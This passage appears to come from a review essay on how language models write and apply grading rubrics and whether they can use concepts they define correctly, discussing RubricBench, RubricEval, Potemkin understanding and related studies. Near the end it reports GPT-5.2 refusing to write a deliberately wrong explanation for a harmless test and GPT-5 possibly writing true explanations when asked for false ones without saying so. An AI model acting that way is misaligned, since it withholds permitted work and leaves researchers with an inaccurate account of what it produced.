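| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
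| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Apart from DeepSeek, the models gained little from their own rubrics, but every model gained at least another 22 points from the human ones. Since only the rubric changed, Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing the rubric is the main bottleneck.

One user in the benchmark asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it, while the model's rubric is about the arithmetic. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The judge applies the model's rubric correctly and prefers the second response, so the error comes from the choice of criterion.

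Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too strong, since a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators left it out.

Writing more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per instruction, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

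The gap is probably smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead automated judges. The human criteria may also be easier to apply, since each had to contain exactly one constraint. In that case, some of the improvement would come from better application rather than better content. But neither point seems likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points across seven models.

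A bad rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%.

The usual claim that models judge better than they generate is mostly about answers to questions. With rubrics, models generate the criteria themselves, and they are worse at writing criteria than at applying them. For example, if a question leaves out a necessary interest rate, a criterion might be that the response asks for it. A model can apply that criterion just by reading the response, but to write it, the model has to notice that the rate is missing and foresee that a response might invent one.

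The result also differs from the one on MiniSCAN, where GPT-4 wrote good grammars but applied them badly. A likely reason is that GPT-4 received feedback on which examples its grammar got wrong, while a model that writes a rubric from the instruction alone gets no feedback on whether its criteria pick the better response.

### How accurately models apply a single criterion

Even with human rubrics, no judge in *RubricBench* scored much above 85%. Some pairs may be ambiguous, but Zhang and colleagues also found errors in how the judges used the rubrics. One judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose that response for its better explanation. Another found that both responses met every criterion and broke the tie with a criterion of its own. In both cases, the judge erred in combining the verdicts, not in checking any single criterion.

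*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on one criterion at a time. A model receives an instruction, a response and a criterion that people wrote or checked, and decides whether the response meets it. The 3,486 items are harder than usual because Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which four models agreed at the first attempt. The remaining items count as easier if the four models agreed after judging each criterion separately. For the harder items, two reasoning models decided the label.

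The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as a percentage. Doubling it and subtracting 100% gives Youden's J. The difference a validator measures is the real difference multiplied by J.

| Judge | Easier items | J | Harder items | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 0.69 | 56.0 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 0.80 | 63.9 | 0.28 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 0.74 | 70.2 | 0.40 |
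| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 0.79 | 75.9 | 0.52 |

If GPT-4o applied criteria like the harder ones to two collections, the measured difference between them would be only about an eighth of the real one. Newer models did not always do better. On the harder items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that set the labels. In a sample of 160 items from both sets, the labels matched human judgment 85% of the time, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

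Accuracy depends heavily on how a model is asked to apply the criteria. On a mixed sample, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first. This fell to 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once, and to 63.4% when it also gave no reasoning. Many systems use whole checklists because they are cheaper, so they apply criteria less accurately than the same model could.

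Comparisons with experts are more favourable to the models:

- In Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini checked more than 3,400 combinations of a response and an expert's criterion in fields such as finance and physics. Its agreement with expert verdicts was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure. On a subset of 367 criteria it reached 0.46, while people without the relevant expertise reached only 0.28.
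- *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three language models with three financial analysts on 4,052 checks of financial reports. The models agreed with the analysts slightly more (an average kappa of 0.69) than the analysts agreed with each other (0.62).
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models with physicians on 50 checks of health advice. Gemini reached 86.5% and DeepSeek 81.7%, neither clearly different from the physicians' own level of about 87%. A third model, Luna, reached only 62.7%.

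The physician comparison is too small to tell confidently whether the better models differ from the doctors. But in these results, good models can apply an expert's criterion about as reliably as another person can, at least in these fields. That fits the finding in *RubricBench* that the same judge does far better when someone else writes the rubric.

All of these tests use criteria that people wrote or checked, so they don't show how well a model applies its own. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, come closer by having models design criteria for evaluating generated text and then score texts with them. They report that the models applied their own criteria reliably overall, but less so on factual and knowledge-intensive tasks, and that evaluation was consistent within a model but fragmented across models. A rubric that works for the model that wrote it may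 therefore give different results when another model applies it. A model may also apply its own criteria consistently even if those criteria are poor.

### Learning criteria from better and worse responses

If models write poor rubrics because they lack feedback, giving them feedback should help. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. A model that writes a rubric from an instruction tends to use general criteria such as clarity and completeness. Two competent responses will usually both meet these criteria, so the criteria don't help to choose between them.

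Their method builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one:

1. A model sees both responses and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The system merges near-duplicates and adds the rest to the bank.
2. A small network learns which criteria to use for which kind of prompt, and the system learns how much weight each criterion should get, so that the better response scores higher.
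3. The system finds the pairs that it still gets wrong or only barely right. A model writes further responses that are plausible but worse than the preferred one, and proposes new criteria to catch them.
4. The system removes criteria that add little, and the process repeats for three rounds in total.

For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria from the bank before it sees any response. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on the *RubricBench* pairs was 59.0% with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with criteria from the bank, and 83.1% with human rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B had also proposed the criteria in the bank, so a model that writes poor rubrics from an instruction alone can propose useful criteria when it has better and worse responses to compare.

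A stronger model did not solve the problem without that information. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with no rubric.

The near-perfect match with human rubrics calls for some caution. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which was also a source for *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the system could still have learned the general preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. People also supplied the preferences used to select and weight the criteria. On safety questions, where human rubrics often specify when a response should refuse, the learned criteria reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

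*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found a similar pattern in scientific writing. A model wrote rubrics for judging how a paper should continue. The first rubrics were mostly long checklists of the specific claims and results a section should contain, and they ranked text by a model above text by human experts. The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics and tracked whether the new rubrics ranked the experts' text higher, which they did by the fourth revision.

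It is less clear whether showing a model good rubrics for other questions is enough. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models often wrote generic and under-specified criteria without examples. When they saw human rubrics for similar questions, they wrote rubrics closer to the human ones. But Tkachenko and colleagues tried expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset and saw no improvement.

Tkachenko and colleagues instead used responses from a strong and a weak model as a rough substitute for human preferences. Their system discards a criterion if the weak model's responses meet it clearly more often than the strong model's. It also generates responses designed to satisfy a rubric and looks for faults the rubric missed. They then ranked eight responses to each task with the finished rubric and with an expert's rubric. The average correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical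 and 0 if they are unrelated, rose from 0.36 for first drafts to 0.43. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but the two kinds of rubric still often ranked responses differently.

### Editing responses to test a rubric

A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know whether making a response satisfy a generated rubric makes it better. A correlation across existing responses does not answer this. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested it by editing the responses.

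They used 105 health questions for which experts had already written rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, answered each question, and three other models wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each answer as little as possible so that it would pass every criterion in a generated rubric. A separate judge graded the answer against the expert rubric before and after the edit. The measure is

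gain = net number of expert criteria that changed from fail to pass / number of expert criteria that failed before the edit

If an answer fails five expert criteria and the edit fixes one without breaking any others, the gain is 20%. For failing edits, the researchers had the model change the answer to violate every generated criterion, then measured the share of previously satisfied expert criteria that the edited answer failed.

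Passing the generated rubrics produced a gain clearly above zero only when Anthropic's Opus-5 wrote them, and that gain was just 11%. Failing the generated rubrics made answers lose 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had satisfied.

Editing answers for one criterion at a time gave a similar result. Fixing an answer that failed a generated criterion had no effect on any expert criterion in 82–87% of cases, compared with 47–57% when the edit made a passing answer fail. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's answers already meet the obvious requirements, which both rubrics include, while the rubrics differ in their more specific requirements. Generated rubrics may therefore be useful for detecting that a model has become worse, but much less useful for improving a good model.

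The asymmetry does not prove that the experts are right and the models wrong. Edits that made answers pass the expert rubrics also barely raised their scores on the generated ones, so the two kinds of rubric penalize different flaws. There is also some reason to doubt the expert rubrics as a standard. They ranked physicians' answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time, although some of the poor answers may have been better than intended.

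Training on generated rubrics can still work, at least for a weaker model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with rewards from their generated rubrics for health questions. On new questions, its score on criteria written by physicians rose by 20.5%. Their rubric generator had an advantage over the ones Skalnes and colleagues tested because it also saw example responses, some written by physicians. The small model probably also had more of the obvious faults that generated criteria can catch than GPT-5.6-Terra did.

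## Concepts defined correctly and then misapplied

Models often write poor grading criteria, but they define established concepts almost perfectly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can also use the concepts they define. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but fails to produce rhyming words when it has to write in that scheme. It seems to recognise that the words don't rhyme when asked about the result.

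They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

### Why a short exam can test a person

An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to everything someone accepts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to everything else. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. Teachers can't check a student's verdict on every possible use, so they ask a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

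A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding. If F_h is the set of all interpretations that people hold, then

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The table shows an invented example with one correct interpretation of "haiku" and three wrong ones.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-8-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about a dog |
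|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Human mistake: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistake no person makes: 5-7-5, but never about animals | yes | no | no |

If people made only these two mistakes, the 5-8-5 poem would be a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation would reject it. A model with the interpretation in the last row also rejects it but gets the dog poem wrong. The dog poem is a potemkin, a case that the model misjudges even though it answered the whole keystone correctly.

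An exam designed for people shows that a model understands a concept only if any misunderstanding the model might have is one that people also have. Otherwise, a model could pass a game theory exam with an interpretation that no student would hold and no examiner thought to test. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source, but they question what the score shows beyond that.

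### The benchmark

The benchmark tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as analogy and slant rhyme; 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because of what one has already invested. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

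| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | Ten examples per concept, which the researchers wrote or took from recent poetry competitions | Write an example that also meets constraints on theme, form and wording; the researchers grade it | Fill a gap so that the text does or does not fit the concept; the researchers grade it |
| Game theory | Ten examples per concept, from economics PhD students | Write a game that meets numerical constraints; a program grades it | Change a game so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it; a program grades it |
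| Psychological biases | 40 Reddit posts, each checked for two biases; three psychologists label each pair | Write a text that shows two biases but not a third; psychologists grade it | Add one line of dialogue to a post to introduce or remove a bias; psychologists grade it |

The examples for classification in literature and game theory were half true and half false, so a model could not do well by approving everything.

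The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate measures how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. Overall, the rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

Only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so these rates are close to the models' ordinary error rates on the same tasks. For the same reason, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether a model that defines a concept correctly uses it better than one that doesn't.

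### Undoing the doubling

The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, although the reported rate is 0.55. Guessing gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks* describes models as failing "catastrophically" when they apply their knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with nearly three quarters of the classifications being right.

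The generation and editing columns need no correction. According to the paper's detailed results, only the classification values are doubled, and the arithmetic confirms it. In game theory, each model generated one example for each of nine concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. If that figure were doubled, GPT-4o would have failed three and a half times, which is impossible. Its rate of 0.25 for editing the twelve literary examples is three failures, and would be one and a half if the figure were doubled. Halving all three columns would understate the errors in generating and editing by half.

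The table gives the raw error rates in per cent, with the doubled classification rate for comparison.

| Model | Classify, as printed | Classify, raw | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
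| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

(One printing of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the overall classification rate as 0.44 in one table and 0.55 in another. The seven models average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like a mistake.)

Every model except Claude 3.5 had a lower raw error rate when classifying than when generating, and for Claude 3.5 the two rates were about equal. Doubling the classification error reverses the order. The doubling corrects for chance, because the doubled rate equals 1 minus the chance-corrected accuracy: (0.725 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A model that knew the answer to 45% of the questions and guessed the rest would have a raw error rate of 27.5%, which doubles to 55%. Generating needs no such correction because guessing doesn't produce a valid sonnet. The raw rate is how often a user can expect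 a wrong verdict, but the doubled rate is the fairer comparison of skill if the models guess when they don't know the answer.

Even the doubled rates do not show that classifying is generally harder, because the order depends on the subject. These are raw error rates in per cent, averaged over the seven models:

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
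| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In game theory, models did much worse at generating than at classifying, with or without the doubling. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all nine generation tasks. Some of these tasks are difficult for reasons that have little to do with the concept. For instance, a model that knows what Pareto optimality is might still fail when it has to write a game in which each player has three options, exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), and no number appears twice.

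Biases are the only subject in which every model had a higher raw error in classifying than in generating. The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate prompt, each model then judged whether each of its own texts was an example. The incoherence score is the share of judgments that contradict what the model was asked to write, again doubled so that guessing scores 1.

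Half the texts are non-examples, so endorsement bias cannot produce a good score. A model that approved every text would contradict itself on all the non-examples and score 1. The newer yes-or-no tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig lack this safeguard.

A second procedure goes beyond the 32 concepts. It starts with MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

1. The model answers a question, and the procedure continues only if the answer is correct.
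2. The model writes five more questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and then also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In a new prompt, the same model grades the answers. A potemkin is any grade that differs from the expected one, such as "incorrect" for an answer that was meant to be correct.

In one case, a Claude model correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins. When grading that answer, the model marked it incorrect.

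The table gives both scores as printed, with the raw percentage in brackets. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate, second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 (32%) | 0.46 (23%) |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 (30.5%) | 0.36 (18%) |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 (9.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.38 (19%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 (4.5%) | 0.86 (43%) |
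| o1-mini | 0.16 (8%) | 0.66 (33%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 (2%) | 0.50 (25%) |
| o3-mini | 0.03 (1.5%) | 0.66 (33%) |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. This fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which contradicted themselves on almost a third of their own examples. On game theory, Claude did slightly worse than guessing. But the other seven models contradicted themselves less than 10% of the time, so most of their errors are more likely to come from a wrong but consistent idea of the concept.

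A high incoherence score doesn't prove that the model misjudged its own examples. GPT-4o had its highest score, 0.88, in game theory, where it also failed seven of nine generation tasks. In some of those contradictions, it may have written a bad example and then correctly judged it to be bad.

### Coherent and wrong

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 110 examples and non-examples of the psychological biases and classified all of them as intended, but its labels differed from the psychologists' on 41% of the Reddit posts.

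A model can judge its own examples consistently and still misapply a concept in at least two ways. It may write and judge by the same mistaken rule, such as a 5-8-5 pattern for haikus. Or it may have roughly the right idea but apply it correctly only in easy cases. A model asked for an example of the sunk cost fallacy can write about someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive, which is easy to recognise afterwards. A long Reddit post about a quarrel is harder to classify, and the model did not choose it. Low incoherence may therefore reflect the examples a model picks more than its grasp of the concept.

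The second procedure uses harder material, since the errors are meant to be subtle and the questions come from many subjects. This is probably why the reasoning models lost their advantage. o3-mini and o1-mini both scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.38.

However, these scores do not show that the reasoning models understood less. Mancoridis and colleagues say the second procedure gives a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. Every disagreement contains a mistake, but the procedure misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer.

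Suppose two models each answer 30% of the new questions wrongly and spot every error they insert on purpose. Half of the answers they grade are sincere and half contain a deliberate error. The first model notices its sincere mistakes when grading, so its grades differ from the expected ones in 15% of all cases, and doubling that gives a score of 0.30. The second model repeats its mistakes when grading and scores 0, the best possible result. The first model gets the worse score, although it gave no more wrong answers than the second and graded more accurately. One model's lower bound can therefore be higher than another's even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

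The bound also applies only to the raw rate. Averaged over the nine models, at least 31% of the graded answers involved a mistake. The doubled figure of 0.62 measures agreement relative to guessing, so it is not a minimum share of answers with mistakes. Some of the mistakes may have little to do with concepts. The prompt told models to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so a small slip in the explanation was enough for a rejection. A model that tried to insert an error but accidentally left the answer correct would also add to the count.

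### Would people do better?

The main claim of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* is about how models differ from people, but the researchers did not give the benchmark to people. They respond to the concern that the tasks may be too hard with a set of examples. They write in the lay summary that models fail tasks that "any human with true conceptual understanding would handle easily".

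Some of the researchers' examples support their claim. One model correctly defined slant rhyme as words that sound similar without fully rhyming, then offered "glow" and "leather". Another, asked to add a line showing the sunk cost fallacy, wrote "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is closer to the opposite. It is hard to imagine someone who understood the concepts making either mistake. But the researchers chose these examples because they look inhuman, so they don't show how many of the other failures do. Someone who knows the definition of Pareto optimality, for example, could easily fail to build a game with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes.

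A human score would settle part of this if people and models were tested under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in such experiments often receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models answer without any examples.

People can also memorise a definition without being able to use it. Many students have recited the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and then failed to find one. If people can do this, a definition is not a keystone even for them, and a model that defines the concept and then misapplies it is making much the same mistake as a person. The framework would be unaffected, but the benchmark would not measure what it is supposed to. Real exams tend to ask students to find the equilibrium as well as define it, so poor performance after a correct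 definition is weak evidence about what an exam score is worth.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that one might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. In a simulation, they required a correct definition plus a varying number of correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 when only a definition was required to 0.40 when four correct classifications were also required. They excluded models that did no better than guessing.

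They call the improvement modest, although the share doubled. Ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If errors were independent, a model that was right about 85% of the time would reach 0.19, and one that was right about 91% of the time would reach 0.40. A person who classified 95% of examples correctly would reach only 0.60. The simulation shows that a few correct answers don't guarantee reliable use of a concept, but without human results it is unclear whether the same test would guarantee it for people.

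The framework also counts a single careless answer as a misunderstanding, because an interpretation assigns a fixed verdict to every case. Cognitive scientists instead distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry". This is hard for models because they receive words as tokens, not letters. Haikus and rhymes may cause similar trouble, since tokens don't show syllables or sounds either. Tokenization can't fully explain the ABAB example, though, because GPT-4o seemed able to tell that its words didn't rhyme. It also has little bearing on the biases, which depend on the meaning of the text.

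*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) also finds that models often state correct principles without reliably applying them, but attributes this to errors in executing the steps rather than a lack of knowledge. That is closer to a performance failure than a misunderstanding, and it resembles GPT-4's trouble applying its own MiniSCAN grammars.

### Contestable labels

The models classified psychological biases least accurately, but the correct answers are also least certain for these biases. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and hides her phone from him. Psychologists had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The post doesn't give enough information to tell whether he does or has good reason to be suspicious. Each label was the majority view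 of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who dissented.

Even among the hand-picked failures, one is debatable. A model had to add a line showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others notice you. It wrote that the narrator feels as if all eyes are on them while they talk, "even though I know they probably aren't". The quoted clause arguably makes the example fail, since someone who knows that others probably aren't watching isn't overestimating their attention. But many people would accept the line as an example of the effect.

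The problem remains without the biases, because the models also misclassified about 25% of the examples in literature and game theory, where the concepts have firmer definitions. The literary labels have a different weakness, because the researchers graded both the definitions and the models' own writing. If they graded the definitions generously or the writing strictly, the gap between defining a concept and applying it would look larger than it is.

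### Related tests on newer models

The models in the benchmark are now old, and nobody appears to have published a re-run with 2026 models. Some newer studies test related abilities.

*KLEAR* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in three Korean language models: knowledge failures, in which the model lacks a fact, and application failures, in which it recalls the right knowledge but misapplies it, for example by misjudging an exception. Application failures made up 21.1% of the errors on questions that require only recall. On questions that require application, they made up between 36.6% and 44.0%, about the same share as knowledge failures. Accuracy fell from 88.5% on the questions that required the least application to 60.0% on those that required the most. *KLEAR* notes that the questions may also differ in subject matter, which could explain some of this fall. The results still suggest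 that applying known facts is a separate difficulty, though not the only one.

The reverse test is to give a model a faulty definition and see whether the model rejects it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models both accepted a falsified definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. These are selected cases, so they don't show that reasoning models are worse at this overall, but they do show one way longer reasoning can mislead a model that is checking a definition. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was asked to judge a definition of demand paging, which loads parts of a program into memory only when the program needs them. The definition left out an essential element. Opus supplied the missing element in its reasoning and then accepted the incomplete definition as correct.

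## Frontier models judging outputs they made to order

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a given property and then, in a new prompt, to judge whether the result had it.

Each test starts from a question in one of five benchmarks, which cover exam subjects, reasoning puzzles, medicine, finance and professional work. The model names the concept behind the question in up to three words, such as "Bayes' rule". The researchers dropped questions for which it named no usable concept, and multiple-choice questions it got wrong in their original form. That left 3,951 instances and 491 concepts. With twelve tests and ten models, each model has only about 33 instances per test, so small differences between models mean little.

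### Three families of test

In the first family, the model changes a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct. For example, it might change "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of England?" so that the answer is London, the option listed just before Paris. The model then has to answer the new question.

In the second family, the model answers a question and gives a reason that is correct, wrong or incomplete, as requested. The sample output for a right answer with a wrong reason is that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five.

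In the third family, the model writes examples, attributes or properties of a concept. For Newton's third law, a valid example is a swimmer who pushes water backward and is pushed forward by it.

The second and third families use yes-or-no questions. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement for each of these tests across all ten models.

| What the model had to write | What it then had to confirm | Score |
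|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reason | Both are correct | 0.66 |
| Correct answer, wrong reason | The answer is correct but the reason is not | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reason | The answer is correct but the reason is incomplete | −0.08 |
| Valid example | It is a valid example | 0.89 |
| Invalid example | It is an invalid example | 0.67 |
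| Example with attributes that it has | It is valid and has all the attributes | 0.78 |
| Example with at least one attribute that it lacks | It does not have all the attributes | 0.91 |
| List of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
| List of properties | The concept reliably has all of them | 0.77 |

The models confirmed valid examples 94% of the time, but agreement was much weaker for altered questions. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran the tests on medical concepts, the two with altered questions averaged 0.47 and 0.61, lower than every other test except the one on incomplete reasons.

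### The "none of the above" test

The instructions for this test give the example question "What is 3 + 5?", with 8 among the options. Changing it to "What is 3 + 15?" makes all the original options wrong, and the model adds "None of the above". When the model later answers the changed question, it should calculate 18, find that 18 is not listed and choose "None of the above".

Gemini 2.5 scored 0.71 on this test, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13. Chance is 1/5, so GPT-5.2's score means it chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time.

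A model can fail this test because it answers the new question wrongly or because its edit left one of the original options correct. In the second case, the model is right to choose that option but still counts as inconsistent. Bad edits could explain many of GPT-5.2's failures, since it had answered the original questions correctly and the instructions called for the smallest change that would work.

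Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether models followed their instructions, but only in form. GPT-5 Pro judged 82% of 200 outputs to be well-formed. The researchers also reviewed 20 outputs themselves, half of which GPT-5 Pro had rejected, and found no violations. Neither check covered whether "None of the above" was really the correct answer.

### Verdicts on whole lists

When Gemini 2.5 rejected its own example of the six-yard line, it gave a single verdict on the example and all the attributes together, so its answer doesn't show what it objected to. Few people would dispute that the line is clearly marked, but Gemini had also listed it as strategically important, which is debatable. One doubtful attribute is enough to reject the whole list, so longer lists are harder to confirm. If a model accepts each of five items 95% of the time, independently, it accepts all five only 77% of the time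 (0.95⁵), which gives a chance-corrected score of about 0.55. Longer lists make it easier to confirm that at least one attribute is wrong, because doubting any one of them is enough.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how large this effect can be. It confirmed only 39% of its own lists of true attributes and 26% of its own lists of examples, for scores of −0.23 and −0.48. But it recognised every list in which it had deliberately included a false attribute. This looks more like strict judging than an unstable grasp of the concepts, although Sonnet may also have written poor lists.

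### Reasons that were meant to be incomplete

The models recognised their deliberately incomplete reasons as incomplete only 46% of the time. Their verdicts were fairly repeatable, so the models were not simply guessing. When the researchers ran some of these instances five times, an average of 86% of the runs gave the most common verdict for that instance, compared with about 69% for coin tosses.

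The reasons may not have been incomplete. The instructions ask for an explanation that would leave an expert unsure of the answer. In their example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig consider this incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors, such as 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the explanation proves that 11 is prime and rules out the other three options.

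One of the failures shown in the paper has a similar problem. GPT-5 had to diagnose a 13-year-old girl's knee pain and give an incomplete justification. It named the right disorder and listed the typical signs, including her age, the sports injury and where the knee was tender. It then judged that this reasoning was not incomplete, which is at least defensible. The low score may therefore show that models struggle to leave out the right information on request, and also that they overlook gaps.

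### Newer and older models

The next table compares models from the same company on six of the tests, again with chance-corrected scores.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, wrong reason | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Invalid example | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
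| Attributes that hold | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| At least one false attribute | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| List of examples | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Gemini 3 did better than Gemini 2.5 on five of the six tests, but mostly by small margins. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored higher than the newer GPT-5.2 on five of the six.

Newer OpenAI models are not necessarily worse judges. GPT-5 confirmed only 47% of the reasons it was supposed to get wrong, but it may sometimes have written true explanations because it was reluctant to write false ones. GPT-5.2 once refused to give a wrong explanation to a question about exercise. The researchers excluded such refusals but would not have noticed if a model gave a correct explanation without saying so.

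### Could the models just be saying yes?

"Yes" is always the consistent answer in the yes-or-no tests, so endorsement bias could affect the scores in two ways, and the tests guard against only one of them.

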